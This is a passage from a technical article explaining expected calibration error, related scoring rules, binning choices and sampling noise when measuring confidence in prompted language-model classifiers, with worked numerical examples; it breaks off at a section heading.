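# Expected Calibration Error and Entropy as Measures of Reliability for Prompted Language Models

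## Prompted classification and what it means for confidence to be calibrated

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In-context learning uses these predictions to do tasks without changing the model's weights. The user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, adds a new case, and reads the answer from the model's prediction of the next token. Typical uses are sorting customer messages, flagging toxic comments and answering multiple-choice questions. Each answer comes with a probability, but that probability may not be a reliable guide to whether the answer is correct. Two common measures for judging its reliability are expected calibration error (ECE) and Shannon entropy. ECE compares the model's probabilities with how often its answers are right over many cases. Entropy measures how widely the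 model spreads its probability in a single case, and can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

Developers rarely publish such checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the nine reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks.

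### From a prompt to a confidence

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, use a sentiment prompt small enough to follow from end to end:

> Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
> Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
> Input: Amazing. Sentiment:

The first two lines are demonstrations, each a review with its correct label. A prompt with *k* demonstrations is a *k*-shot prompt, so this one is two-shot. The last line repeats the format and stops where the label belongs. The model processes the prompt from left to right and returns, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

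A prompted language model can assign probability to tokens other than the two labels. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "Positive" gets 0.21 and "Negative" 0.14. The other 0.65 is on tokens like "Great", a lower-case "positive", or a line break. The prediction is "Positive" because it is the more probable label, and the model's confidence is the probability of that label, 0.21.

That could mean 0.21. Or it could mean the probability rescaled over the allowed labels,

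$$q(y) = \frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} P(y' \mid C, x)}$$

where *C* stands for the demonstrations, *x* for the new input and *L* for the set of labels. The two labels together hold 0.35, and 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60. Dividing by a common total cannot change which label comes out on top, so accuracy is identical under either convention. The verdict on confidence is not. If the model labels nine in ten such reviews correctly, the raw figure is too low by 0.69 and the rescaled one by 0.30.

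Papers differ on whether they rescale the label probabilities to sum to one, and the choice is not always clear. Zhao and colleagues rescale. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a zero-shot confidence of 0.214 on AGNews, a news-sorting task with four labels. That figure looks like a raw probability, because the largest of four rescaled probabilities would be at least 0.25.

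Researchers understand fairly well why so much probability falls outside the labels. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that different wordings of the same answer share a fixed amount of probability. On a question about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when the experimenters rewrote the correct option as "U.S. of A." Rescaling does not fix this, because it uses only the probabilities of the strings on the list.

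*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the missing probability cannot change the prediction when it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If the top answer has 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 is missing. Giving all of it to the runner-up would raise that answer to 0.45, which is still below 0.55. In the film-review example, 0.65 is missing and the gap is 0.07, so the missing probability could change the prediction.

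They also found that a single demonstration showing the answer choices sharply raised the total probability on those choices, to nearly 100% when the prompt listed them by letter. Accuracy did not always rise with it, and for two of the older models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, accuracy was highest where the total was lowest. So adding demonstrations can raise raw confidence simply because the model has learned the format. Rescaled confidence avoids this problem but discards the total. Probabilities of 0.0021 and 0.0014 also rescale to 0.60, even though a model that produced them is very unlikely to answer with a label at all.

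### Which tokens count as the label

Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 15 models, keeping the weights and questions the same. Using the token with the space raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut its ECE from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points. For Gemma 3 4B, ECE fell from 7.40 to 1.74. Most models improved, though Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's ECE rose from 3.91 to 4.87.

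Labels of several tokens bring more trouble. Some earlier work looked only at the first token, which fails outright on a five-point sentiment scale, where "very positive" and "very negative" both begin with "very". The full probability of a label is a product, with each token's probability conditional on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid C, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid C, x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

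A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to get lower scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B heavily over-predicted short labels like "Health" and "Sports" on a set of Yahoo questions. The standard fix is to take the *n*-th root of an *n*-token label's probability, which is the geometric mean over its tokens. This creates a new bias, because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &", which raises that label's average regardless of the question.

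*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) avoids both problems by arranging the label tokens in a tree. Its toy example has four labels: card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred. At the root, the only valid tokens are "card" and "cash", and the method rescales the model's probabilities over those two alone. It then appends "card" to the prompt, runs the model again, and rescales over "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in". Only "_transit" can follow "card_in", so it gets probability 1 and the extra token doesn't lower the label's probability. Each label's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. If "card" gets 0.8 and the three continuations get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the card labels end up with 0.40, 0.16 and 0.24, which leaves 0.20 for cash_transferred. The label probabilities always sum to one,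 but the method needs several runs of the model per input.

Rescaling at each branch can give different confidences from rescaling whole labels at the end. Suppose the raw probabilities are 0.4 for "card" and 0.1 for "cash", and that only half of the model's probability after "card" falls on valid continuations, while all of it does after "cash". The card labels then have a total raw probability of 0.20, against 0.10 for cash_transferred, so rescaling whole labels gives the card labels a share of two thirds. Rescaling at each branch gives them four fifths. Neither figure is wrong, but confidences from the two procedures are not comparable.

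All these methods need token probabilities, which providers of closed models expose only in part. One substitute is to sample the answer many times and count how often each answer appears. Dhar and colleagues simulated this with 20 samples, which lim its confidences to steps of 0.05. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the next-word probabilities models gave when continuing a sentence with those they gave when the same task was put as a question. The two sets of probabilities disagreed, and in general they disagreed more the further the task and wording were from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy tested Flan-T5 and GPT-3-era models on grammar and plausibility, not confidence. Still, a stated "80% sure" is a separate measurement from a token probability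 of 0.8, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that a model can be well calibrated on either one and badly on the other.

### Calibration as a property of many predictions

Once there is a confidence for every prediction, calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the reviews to which the model gives confidence 0.60, it should label 60% correctly. The usual formula, which *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) quotes from Guo and colleagues' 2017 work on neural networks, is

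$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1]$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted label, *Y* the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition concerns a population of cases. No single prediction can satisfy or violate it, and "Amazing." with its 0.60 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated taken alone.

This is confidence calibration, and it ignores everything except the winning label. Zhang and colleagues also set out a stricter condition on the whole distribution, often called canonical calibration:

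$$P(Y = y \mid q(X) = \mathbf{q}) = q_y \quad \text{for every label } y \text{ and every distribution } \mathbf{q}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to Positive, 0.3 to Neutral and 0.1 to Negative for every review, in a collection where the true shares are 60%, 10% and 30%. It always predicts Positive with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated even though its probabilities for Neutral and Negative are swapped.

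Even with only two labels, the stricter condition can fail when confidence calibration holds. Suppose a prompt biases a model towards Positive, so that at confidence 0.8 its Positive predictions are right 70% of the time and its Negative predictions 90% of the time. If there are equally many of each, the pooled accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, as confidence calibration requires. ECE in its usual form tests only this pooled condition, so it does not detect the bias.

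Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that always reports confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user find the 30% of answers that are wrong. A program that answers "Positive" with confidence 0.5 without reading anything is even less useful, yet it is also calibrated on a collection split evenly between good and bad reviews. Conversely, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.6 is very accurate but badly calibrated.

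### The other meaning of "calibration"

Much of the literature on prompting uses "calibration" to mean adjusting label probabilities to improve predictions. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their two-shot prompt favoured one label even without a review to classify. When they replaced the review "Amazing." with the meaningless string "N/A", GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased prompt would give 50%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the meaningless input. They compare this to zeroing a weighing scale, and say in a footnote that their goal of better predictions is distinct from aligning confidence with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who study whether confidence matches accuracy, also distinguish their work from papers that "calibrate" to raise accuracy.

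The invented review shows that the two aims have little to do with each other. Dividing 0.60 by 0.618 and 0.40 by 0.382, then rescaling, gives Positive 0.48 and Negative 0.52. The predicted label changes to Negative, which is wrong for "Amazing.", and the confidence drops from 0.60 to 0.52. The calculation uses no information about how often the model is right. Such a correction may well raise accuracy over a whole dataset, but the new confidences may or may not match the new accuracy.

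Some papers conflate the meanings of "calibration." *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) defines it as the match between predicted probability and observed accuracy, then applies contextual calibration to improve that match. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the word can also mean any procedure that makes confidences accurate. It is clearer to keep "calibration" for the statistical sense, and to use "label-bias correction" for removing a prompt's preference among labels and "recalibration" for adjusting confidence afterwards to match accuracy.

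### Scores that reward more than calibration

A model can be calibrated but useless, so most careful studies report other measures besides ECE. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true frequency, so overstating or understating confidence cannot lower the expected penalty.

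The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. If a model says *p* and is right with frequency *r*, its expected penalty is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = (p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The term $(p-r)^2$ vanishes when the model is calibrated. The remainder, $r(1-r)$, shrinks only if the model can separate cases it nearly always gets right from cases it gets wrong. One version of the Brier score uses only the confidence in the chosen label, while Dhar and colleagues sum the squared differences over all labels. If the model labels the film review Positive with confidence 0.60 and that label is correct, the first version gives 0.16 and the second gives 0.32.

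Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and the penalty has no upper limit.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Because it depends only on the ranking, adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged, so it is not a proper scoring rule.

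Three invented models show how the scores differ. Each is right 70% of the time on a two-label task. The Brier column uses only the probability of the chosen label.

| Confidence | Share correct | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 on half the cases, 0.50 on the rest | 90% and 50% | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 on half the cases, 0.59 on the rest | 90% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

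The model in the last row is overconfident by 0.09 at every confidence level, while the model that always reports 0.70 is perfectly calibrated. The overconfident model still has a better Brier score and NLL, because a user can tell from its confidence which half of the answers to check.

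## How expected calibration error is computed

The last model in the table above is overconfident by 0.09 at both of its confidence levels, so its expected calibration error is 0.09. The general definition averages this gap over all the confidences a model produces. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\,\left|\,P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) - p\,\right|\,\right]$$

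using the same symbols as the calibration condition in the previous section.

The formula needs the accuracy at every exact confidence. That is easy for a model with only two confidence values, but a language model may give one review a confidence of 0.8137 and never produce that number again. The observed accuracy at 0.8137 is then either 0% or 100%, which says almost nothing about the true rate. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare averages:

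$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*. For the predictions in each bin, acc is the share that are correct and conf is the mean confidence. The only inputs are a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each prediction.

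### Where the formula comes from

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced the binned measure in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They used it again in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), the paper that later work usually cites. Both papers deal with two-outcome problems. They sort the predicted probabilities of the positive outcome into ten bins, then compare each bin's mean probability with its share of positive cases.

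Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that this left open how to draw the bins and what to do with more than two classes. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width and kept only the probability of the predicted label, so they compared confidence with accuracy. Most papers on language models use this version.

The change matters even when there are only two labels. At confidence 0.8, the biased prompt from the previous section is right on 70% of its Positive predictions and 90% of its Negative ones. The 2017 version pools these predictions and gives an ECE of zero. The original version separates them by the probability the model gives to Positive. Where that probability is 0.8, 70% of the reviews are positive, and where it is 0.2, 10% are. Both gaps are 0.10, so the original ECE is 0.10 and reflects the bias.

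The number of bins varies between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15, and *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* used 10. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to choose the number in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, which tested 30 open-weight models on prompts with two demonstrations. The number of bins can change the result considerably (see the next section).

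### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 20 predictions that fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.125, which some papers would print as 12.5%.

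A reliability diagram plots the same data with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model would have all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. This model has one point on the diagonal, at (0.60, 0.60), and two below it, at (0.80, 0.60) and (0.95, 0.80). Each point's vertical distance from the diagonal is its gap in the table.

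The diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that it can mislead when some bins hold very few predictions. In the example, the point furthest from the diagonal represents 5 predictions and contributes less to ECE than the point for the 10 most confident predictions. In one figure, Guo and colleagues place a histogram of the confidences above each diagram, which shows how the predictions are distributed across the bins.

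The model's mean confidence is 0.825 and its accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 0.70. The difference, 0.125, equals the ECE because no bin is underconfident. When all nonzero gaps have the same sign, they don't cancel in the weighted sum, so the ECE equals the absolute difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy.

If the model gets 4 of the 5 predictions in the lowest bin right instead of 3, that bin becomes underconfident by 0.20 and adds 0.05 to ECE, which rises to 0.175. Accuracy rises to 0.75, so the difference between mean confidence and accuracy falls to 0.075. ECE is larger because it includes both underconfidence and overconfidence, which partly cancel in the difference between the averages.

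### What the single number leaves out

An ECE of 0.125 could also describe an underconfident model, with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.825. Someone deciding which answers to check by hand would want to know whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. ECE alone doesn't show this, but ECE and accuracy together sometimes do. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident bin cannot exceed the share of wrong answers in that bin. Overconfident bins therefore contribute at most the overall error rate to ECE, and any ECE above that rate must come from underconfident bins.

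For LLaMA-30B with one demonstration on SST-2, a set of film reviews, *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* reports an accuracy of 0.930 and an ECE of 0.163. Overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, 0.070, to the ECE, so at least 0.093 comes from underconfidence. Label probabilities that have not been rescaled could produce this underconfidence.

ECE can also be low even when one bin has a large gap, because it averages the gaps across bins. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues proposed maximum calibration error (MCE) alongside ECE. MCE is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 in the worked example. The two measures can differ greatly. Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.44% and an MCE of 19.36% for a network that reads house numbers.

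A large MCE can be due to chance, though. If a bin contains only one prediction, made with confidence 0.62, and it is wrong, MCE is at least 0.62. In a test of 1,000 cases, the same mistake adds only 0.0006 to ECE. Guo and colleagues found MCE very sensitive to the binning and less suited to small test sets. A compromise is to square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight without making the result depend on one bin alone. The worked example then scores 0.146 instead of 0.125. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use this squared form as their main definition of calibration error, so their figures are not directly comparable with ECE.

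ECE leaves out the probabilities of the labels that the model did not choose. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. ECE uses only the 50%, though the 10% may matter more to the patient.

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed class-wise ECE to cover all the labels. It bins the probabilities of each label separately, whether or not the model chose that label, and averages the results over the *C* labels:

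$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,j}|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{freq}_j(B_{m,j}) - \text{prob}_j(B_{m,j})\,\bigr|$$

$B_{m,j}$ is the set of cases where the model's probability for label *j* falls in bin *m*. In that set, $\text{freq}_j$ is the share of cases whose true label is *j*, and $\text{prob}_j$ is the mean probability the model gave to *j*. For the biased sentiment prompt, class-wise ECE is 0.10, while ordinary ECE is zero.

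Kull and colleagues found the same kind of hidden error in a ten-class image classifier recalibrated with temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidences using one number fitted on held-out data. A statistical test at the 1% level no longer rejected the hypothesis that the classifier's confidences were calibrated (p = 0.017). The test did reject class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001), because the probabilities were consistently too high for some classes and too low for others.

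The choice of measure can also change how good a recalibration method looks. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. This method replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data. It reduced ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, or 78%, but reduced a version of ECE computed separately for each class from 0.224 to 0.181, or 19%. Histogram binning corrects almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures, so its improvement was bound to look larger under ECE.

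Class-wise ECE can be misleadingly low when there are many labels. Most labels get a probability close to zero in most cases and are usually wrong, so many tiny gaps pull the average down. Suppose a model chooses among ten equally common labels, always gives its choice a probability of 0.90, is right 80% of the time, and spreads its remaining probability and its mistakes evenly over the other labels. Its ECE is 0.10, but its class-wise ECE is 0.02. Class-wise ECE is therefore hard to compare with ordinary ECE, or between tasks with different numbers of labels.

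Nixon and colleagues call the class-wise measure "static calibration error". But according to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used implementation under that name pools the probabilities of all the labels before comparing them with outcomes. For the biased sentiment prompt, pooling makes the errors cancel, so the result is again zero.

A model can have a class-wise error of zero and still get the whole distribution wrong. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove this for any model able to output every possible distribution. With four labels, there are data on which such a model's ECE and class-wise error are both zero, but the root-mean-square distance between its probabilities and the true ones is at least 0.86, out of a maximum of 1.41.

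### Three checks on a published figure

A reader who has only a paper's results table cannot recompute ECE, but can often tell whether the printed value is possible.

**ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.** The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\text{ECE} \;\geq\; \Bigl|\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| \;=\; |\,\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\,|$$

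Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that grouping predictions into bins never raises the measured calibration error, because errors inside a bin can cancel. With a single bin, the error is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so ECE can't be smaller than that gap. If a paper reports a mean confidence of 0.90, an accuracy of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.08, the gap is 0.15, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong or comes from different data. This check works for any set of bins, provided the code uses the actual mean confidence in each bin and not its midpoint. It also works for averages over repeated runs, as long as all three figures are averaged over the same runs.

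**With *C* rescaled labels and accuracy *a*, ECE cannot exceed 1 − *a*/*C*.** The gap in a bin is never larger than the average gap of its individual predictions, where the gap of one prediction is 1 minus the confidence if it is right, and the confidence itself if it is wrong. When the label probabilities sum to one, the largest of them is at least 1/*C*. A right answer therefore has a gap of at most 1 − 1/*C*, and a wrong one a gap of at most 1:

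$$\text{ECE} \;\leq\; a\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) + (1-a) \;=\; 1 - \frac{a}{C}$$

A model that is right 90% of the time on a two-label task can have an ECE of at most 0.55. It would reach that limit only if it were completely certain whenever it was wrong and had a confidence close to 0.50 whenever it was right. Few models come near this. An ECE above 0.55 most likely means that the confidences were raw probabilities, which can fall well below 1/*C*, or that the paper contains a mistake.

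**ECE cannot exceed 1 − exp(−NLL).** This check starts from the same gaps for individual predictions. Write $q_i$ for the probability the model gives to the true label in case *i*. If the prediction is right, its gap is exactly $1 - q_i$. If it is wrong, the confidence went to a different label, and since the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the gap is at most $1 - q_i$. ECE is therefore at most 1 minus the average of $q_i$. That average is never smaller than the geometric mean of the $q_i$, which is exp(−NLL), so

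$$\text{ECE} \;\leq\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \;\leq\; 1 - e^{-\text{NLL}}$$

Suppose the worked example has two labels and each prediction's confidence equals the mean confidence of its bin. The average probability of the true label is then 0.655, and the NLL is 0.683. The chain of inequalities is 0.125 ≤ 0.345 ≤ 0.495.

The check is most useful when NLL is low. With an NLL of 0.10, ECE can be at most 0.095, while with an NLL of 1.5 it can be as high as 0.78. The results of Guo and colleagues pass the check. Their house-number network has an NLL of 0.084, so its ECE can be at most 0.081, and the reported value is 0.0044.

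NLL must be averaged per prediction and use natural logarithms; if a paper uses base 2, the limit is 1 − 2^(−NLL). The ECE and NLL should also come from the same probabilities. Rescaling can only raise the probability of the true label, so a raw NLL is never lower than the rescaled one and gives a valid, if looser, limit for a rescaled ECE. A limit computed from a rescaled NLL may not hold for a raw ECE, because the rescaled NLL can be low even when the raw confidences are tiny.

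If a paper reports a Brier score instead of NLL, the square root of that score also gives an upper limit on ECE. Gruber and Buettner prove that ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score summed over all labels, which is 0.67 in the worked example. The same holds for the Brier score that uses only the chosen label's probability, which gives a tighter limit of 0.47.

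## Where expected calibration error misleads

A published ECE can pass these three checks and still mislead. Its value depends on how the analyst draws the bins and how many cases the test contains. It can be zero for a model whose confidence carries no information about which answers are right, or for a mixture of prompts that are each badly calibrated.

### The choice of bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of predictions, grouped in order of confidence.

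Equal-width and equal-count bins can give different ECEs for the same predictions. In the version of the previous section's worked example where 4 of the 5 least confident predictions are right, ten equal-width bins keep the three confidence values apart and give an ECE of 0.175. Two equal-count bins put the predictions at 0.60 and 0.80 together. Their mean confidence is 0.70 and 7 of the 10 are right, so that bin adds nothing to ECE, which drops to 0.075.

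The number of bins affects ECE because underconfidence and overconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence for half its answers, of which 99% are right, and 1.00 for the other half, of which 94% are right. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.975 and accuracy is 0.965, so ECE is 0.01. With twenty bins, the two halves fall in separate bins, and ECE is 0.05.

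Language models that state their confidence as a number cluster on a few values in this way. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2 for a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 MMLU questions. It gave 95 on 41% of them, and its three most common numbers accounted for 83%. The paper's text says that ECE changes by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but its table shows a change from 0.082 to 0.102, which is 24%. With ten equal-count bins, ECE was 0.051.

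Rankings seem to hold up better than the values themselves. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave a lower ECE than the usual 0 to 100 whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, gave models eight demonstrations and MMLU questions in 15 languages. LLaMA 3 and Aya, the two models they rechecked with different bin counts, were better calibrated in English than in other languages at every count from 5 to 25. (Some of that paper's ECE figures have another problem, described below.)

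But the size of a difference in ECE can change with the type of bin even when the ranking doesn't. Switching to the 0–20 scale cut GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten equal-count bins, which is too small a change to mean much on 1,000 questions. LLaMA-4-Maverick shows the same pattern. Most of the apparent benefit of the shorter scale therefore depends on the type of bin.

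Equal-count bins also cause problems when many answers share the same confidence. If 41% of the values are exactly 0.95, about four of the ten bins contain almost only that value. Unless the code keeps ties together, which of these bins an answer goes in depends on the order of the data file.

Equal-count bins are usually a better choice than equal-width bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) tested calibration error estimators on simulated data. They fitted a distribution of confidences and a curve of true accuracy to real image classifiers, calculated the true calibration error from these, and then drew samples to measure how far each estimate was from it. Every binned estimator they tried came closer to the true error with equal-count bins.

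They also proposed a way to choose the number of bins, called ECE-sweep. The procedure starts with two equal-count bins and checks that the more confident bin is at least as accurate as the other. It then tries three bins, four, and so on, stopping at the first count where accuracy falls from one bin to the next. It uses the last count before that. The reasoning is that a model's true accuracy should not drop as its confidence rises, so an observed drop is probably noise. Moore and colleagues chose their bins this way.

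That assumption can fail for stated confidence. In the example with 0.95 and 1.00, accuracy really is lower at 1.00 than at 0.95. Even two bins break the rule, so ECE-sweep uses a single bin and reports an ECE of 0.01. It's worth checking a histogram of the confidences, and the accuracy for each common value, before trusting any binned figure.

### Sampling noise counts as error

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero. Suppose a bin holds *n* predictions with confidence *p*, and each has exactly that chance of being right. The number of right answers varies like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, so the observed accuracy has mean *p* and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Unless *n* is small, its distribution is close to normal. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.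 The expected gap is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\,\text{acc} - p\,| \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With 300 cases in ten equal bins, all at *p* = 0.8, each bin holds 30 cases and has an expected absolute gap of 0.058. Some bins come out too high and others too low, but ECE averages the absolute gaps, so they do not cancel, and the expected ECE is also 0.058. With 3,000 cases, it falls to 0.018.

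This noise floor grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The table shows the floor for *p* = 0.8, with the cases spread evenly over the bins.

| Cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 3,000 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 14,000 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

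The last row has roughly as many questions as the full MMLU test. Only bins that contain predictions add noise, so a model that uses only a few confidence values has a lower floor under equal-width bins.

ECE also varies from sample to sample. With 300 predictions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would usually score between 0.03 and 0.09, so two prompts with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.08 might be equally well calibrated.

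Published comparisons sometimes rest on even fewer cases. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE to four decimal places on 187 scientific claims. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's combined confidence score has an ECE of 0.1989, against 0.1943 for one of its two components, a score based on token probabilities. The difference of 0.0046 is smaller than a single claim's share of the sample, 0.0053. Under the assumptions of the table, a perfectly calibrated method would have an ECE of about 0.07 on a test of this size. Some other differences in the paper are much too large to be noise. With GPT-4o-mini on 190 harder claims, the combined score had an ECE of 0.2076, against 0.3937 for stated confidence.

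Noise adds much less to ECE when the real error is large, so subtracting the noise floor from a published ECE would be a mistake. If a model is right 65% of the time at confidence 0.8, the expected gap in bins of 30 cases is 0.153, barely above the true 0.15. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found the worst bias in perfectly calibrated models. They simulated such a model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, and the ECE was consistently large.

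Using fewer bins reduces noise but lets more real calibration errors cancel within a bin. With limited data, a binned estimate can therefore be too high or too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size.

A better correction works on each bin separately. It is simplest for squared gaps, because the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed accuracy. The data provide an estimate of that variance, and the debiased estimator subtracts it:

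$$(\text{acc} - \text{conf})^2 \;-\; \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{n-1}$$

If a bin has 30 predictions with mean confidence 0.80 and 21 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10, and its square is 0.0100. Subtracting the estimated variance of 0.0072 leaves 0.0028. The square root of that is 0.053, about half the observed gap. The corrected value in a single bin can be negative, so the estimator averages the corrected values over all bins before taking the square root.

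The debiased estimator comes from weather forecasting. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the ordinary estimate needs grows in proportion to the bins. Going from 10 bins to 40 therefore takes about twice as much data with the debiased estimator, compared with four times as much with the ordinary one. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep did better on miscalibrated ones.

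Anyone with the raw confidences can also measure the noise floor directly by simulation. Each run keeps the model's confidences, marks each prediction right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and computes ECE. A thousand runs show the range of ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on this test with these bins. If the model's actual ECE lies within that range, the test has not shown any miscalibration.

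Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test cases with replacement, do not remove the bias. For LLaMA 3 in English, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 4.61% with a 95% interval from 3.93% to 8.81%. The reported value lies near the bottom of the interval, as expected, because resampling adds a second round of noise, which also raises ECE.

### A constant confidence can score zero

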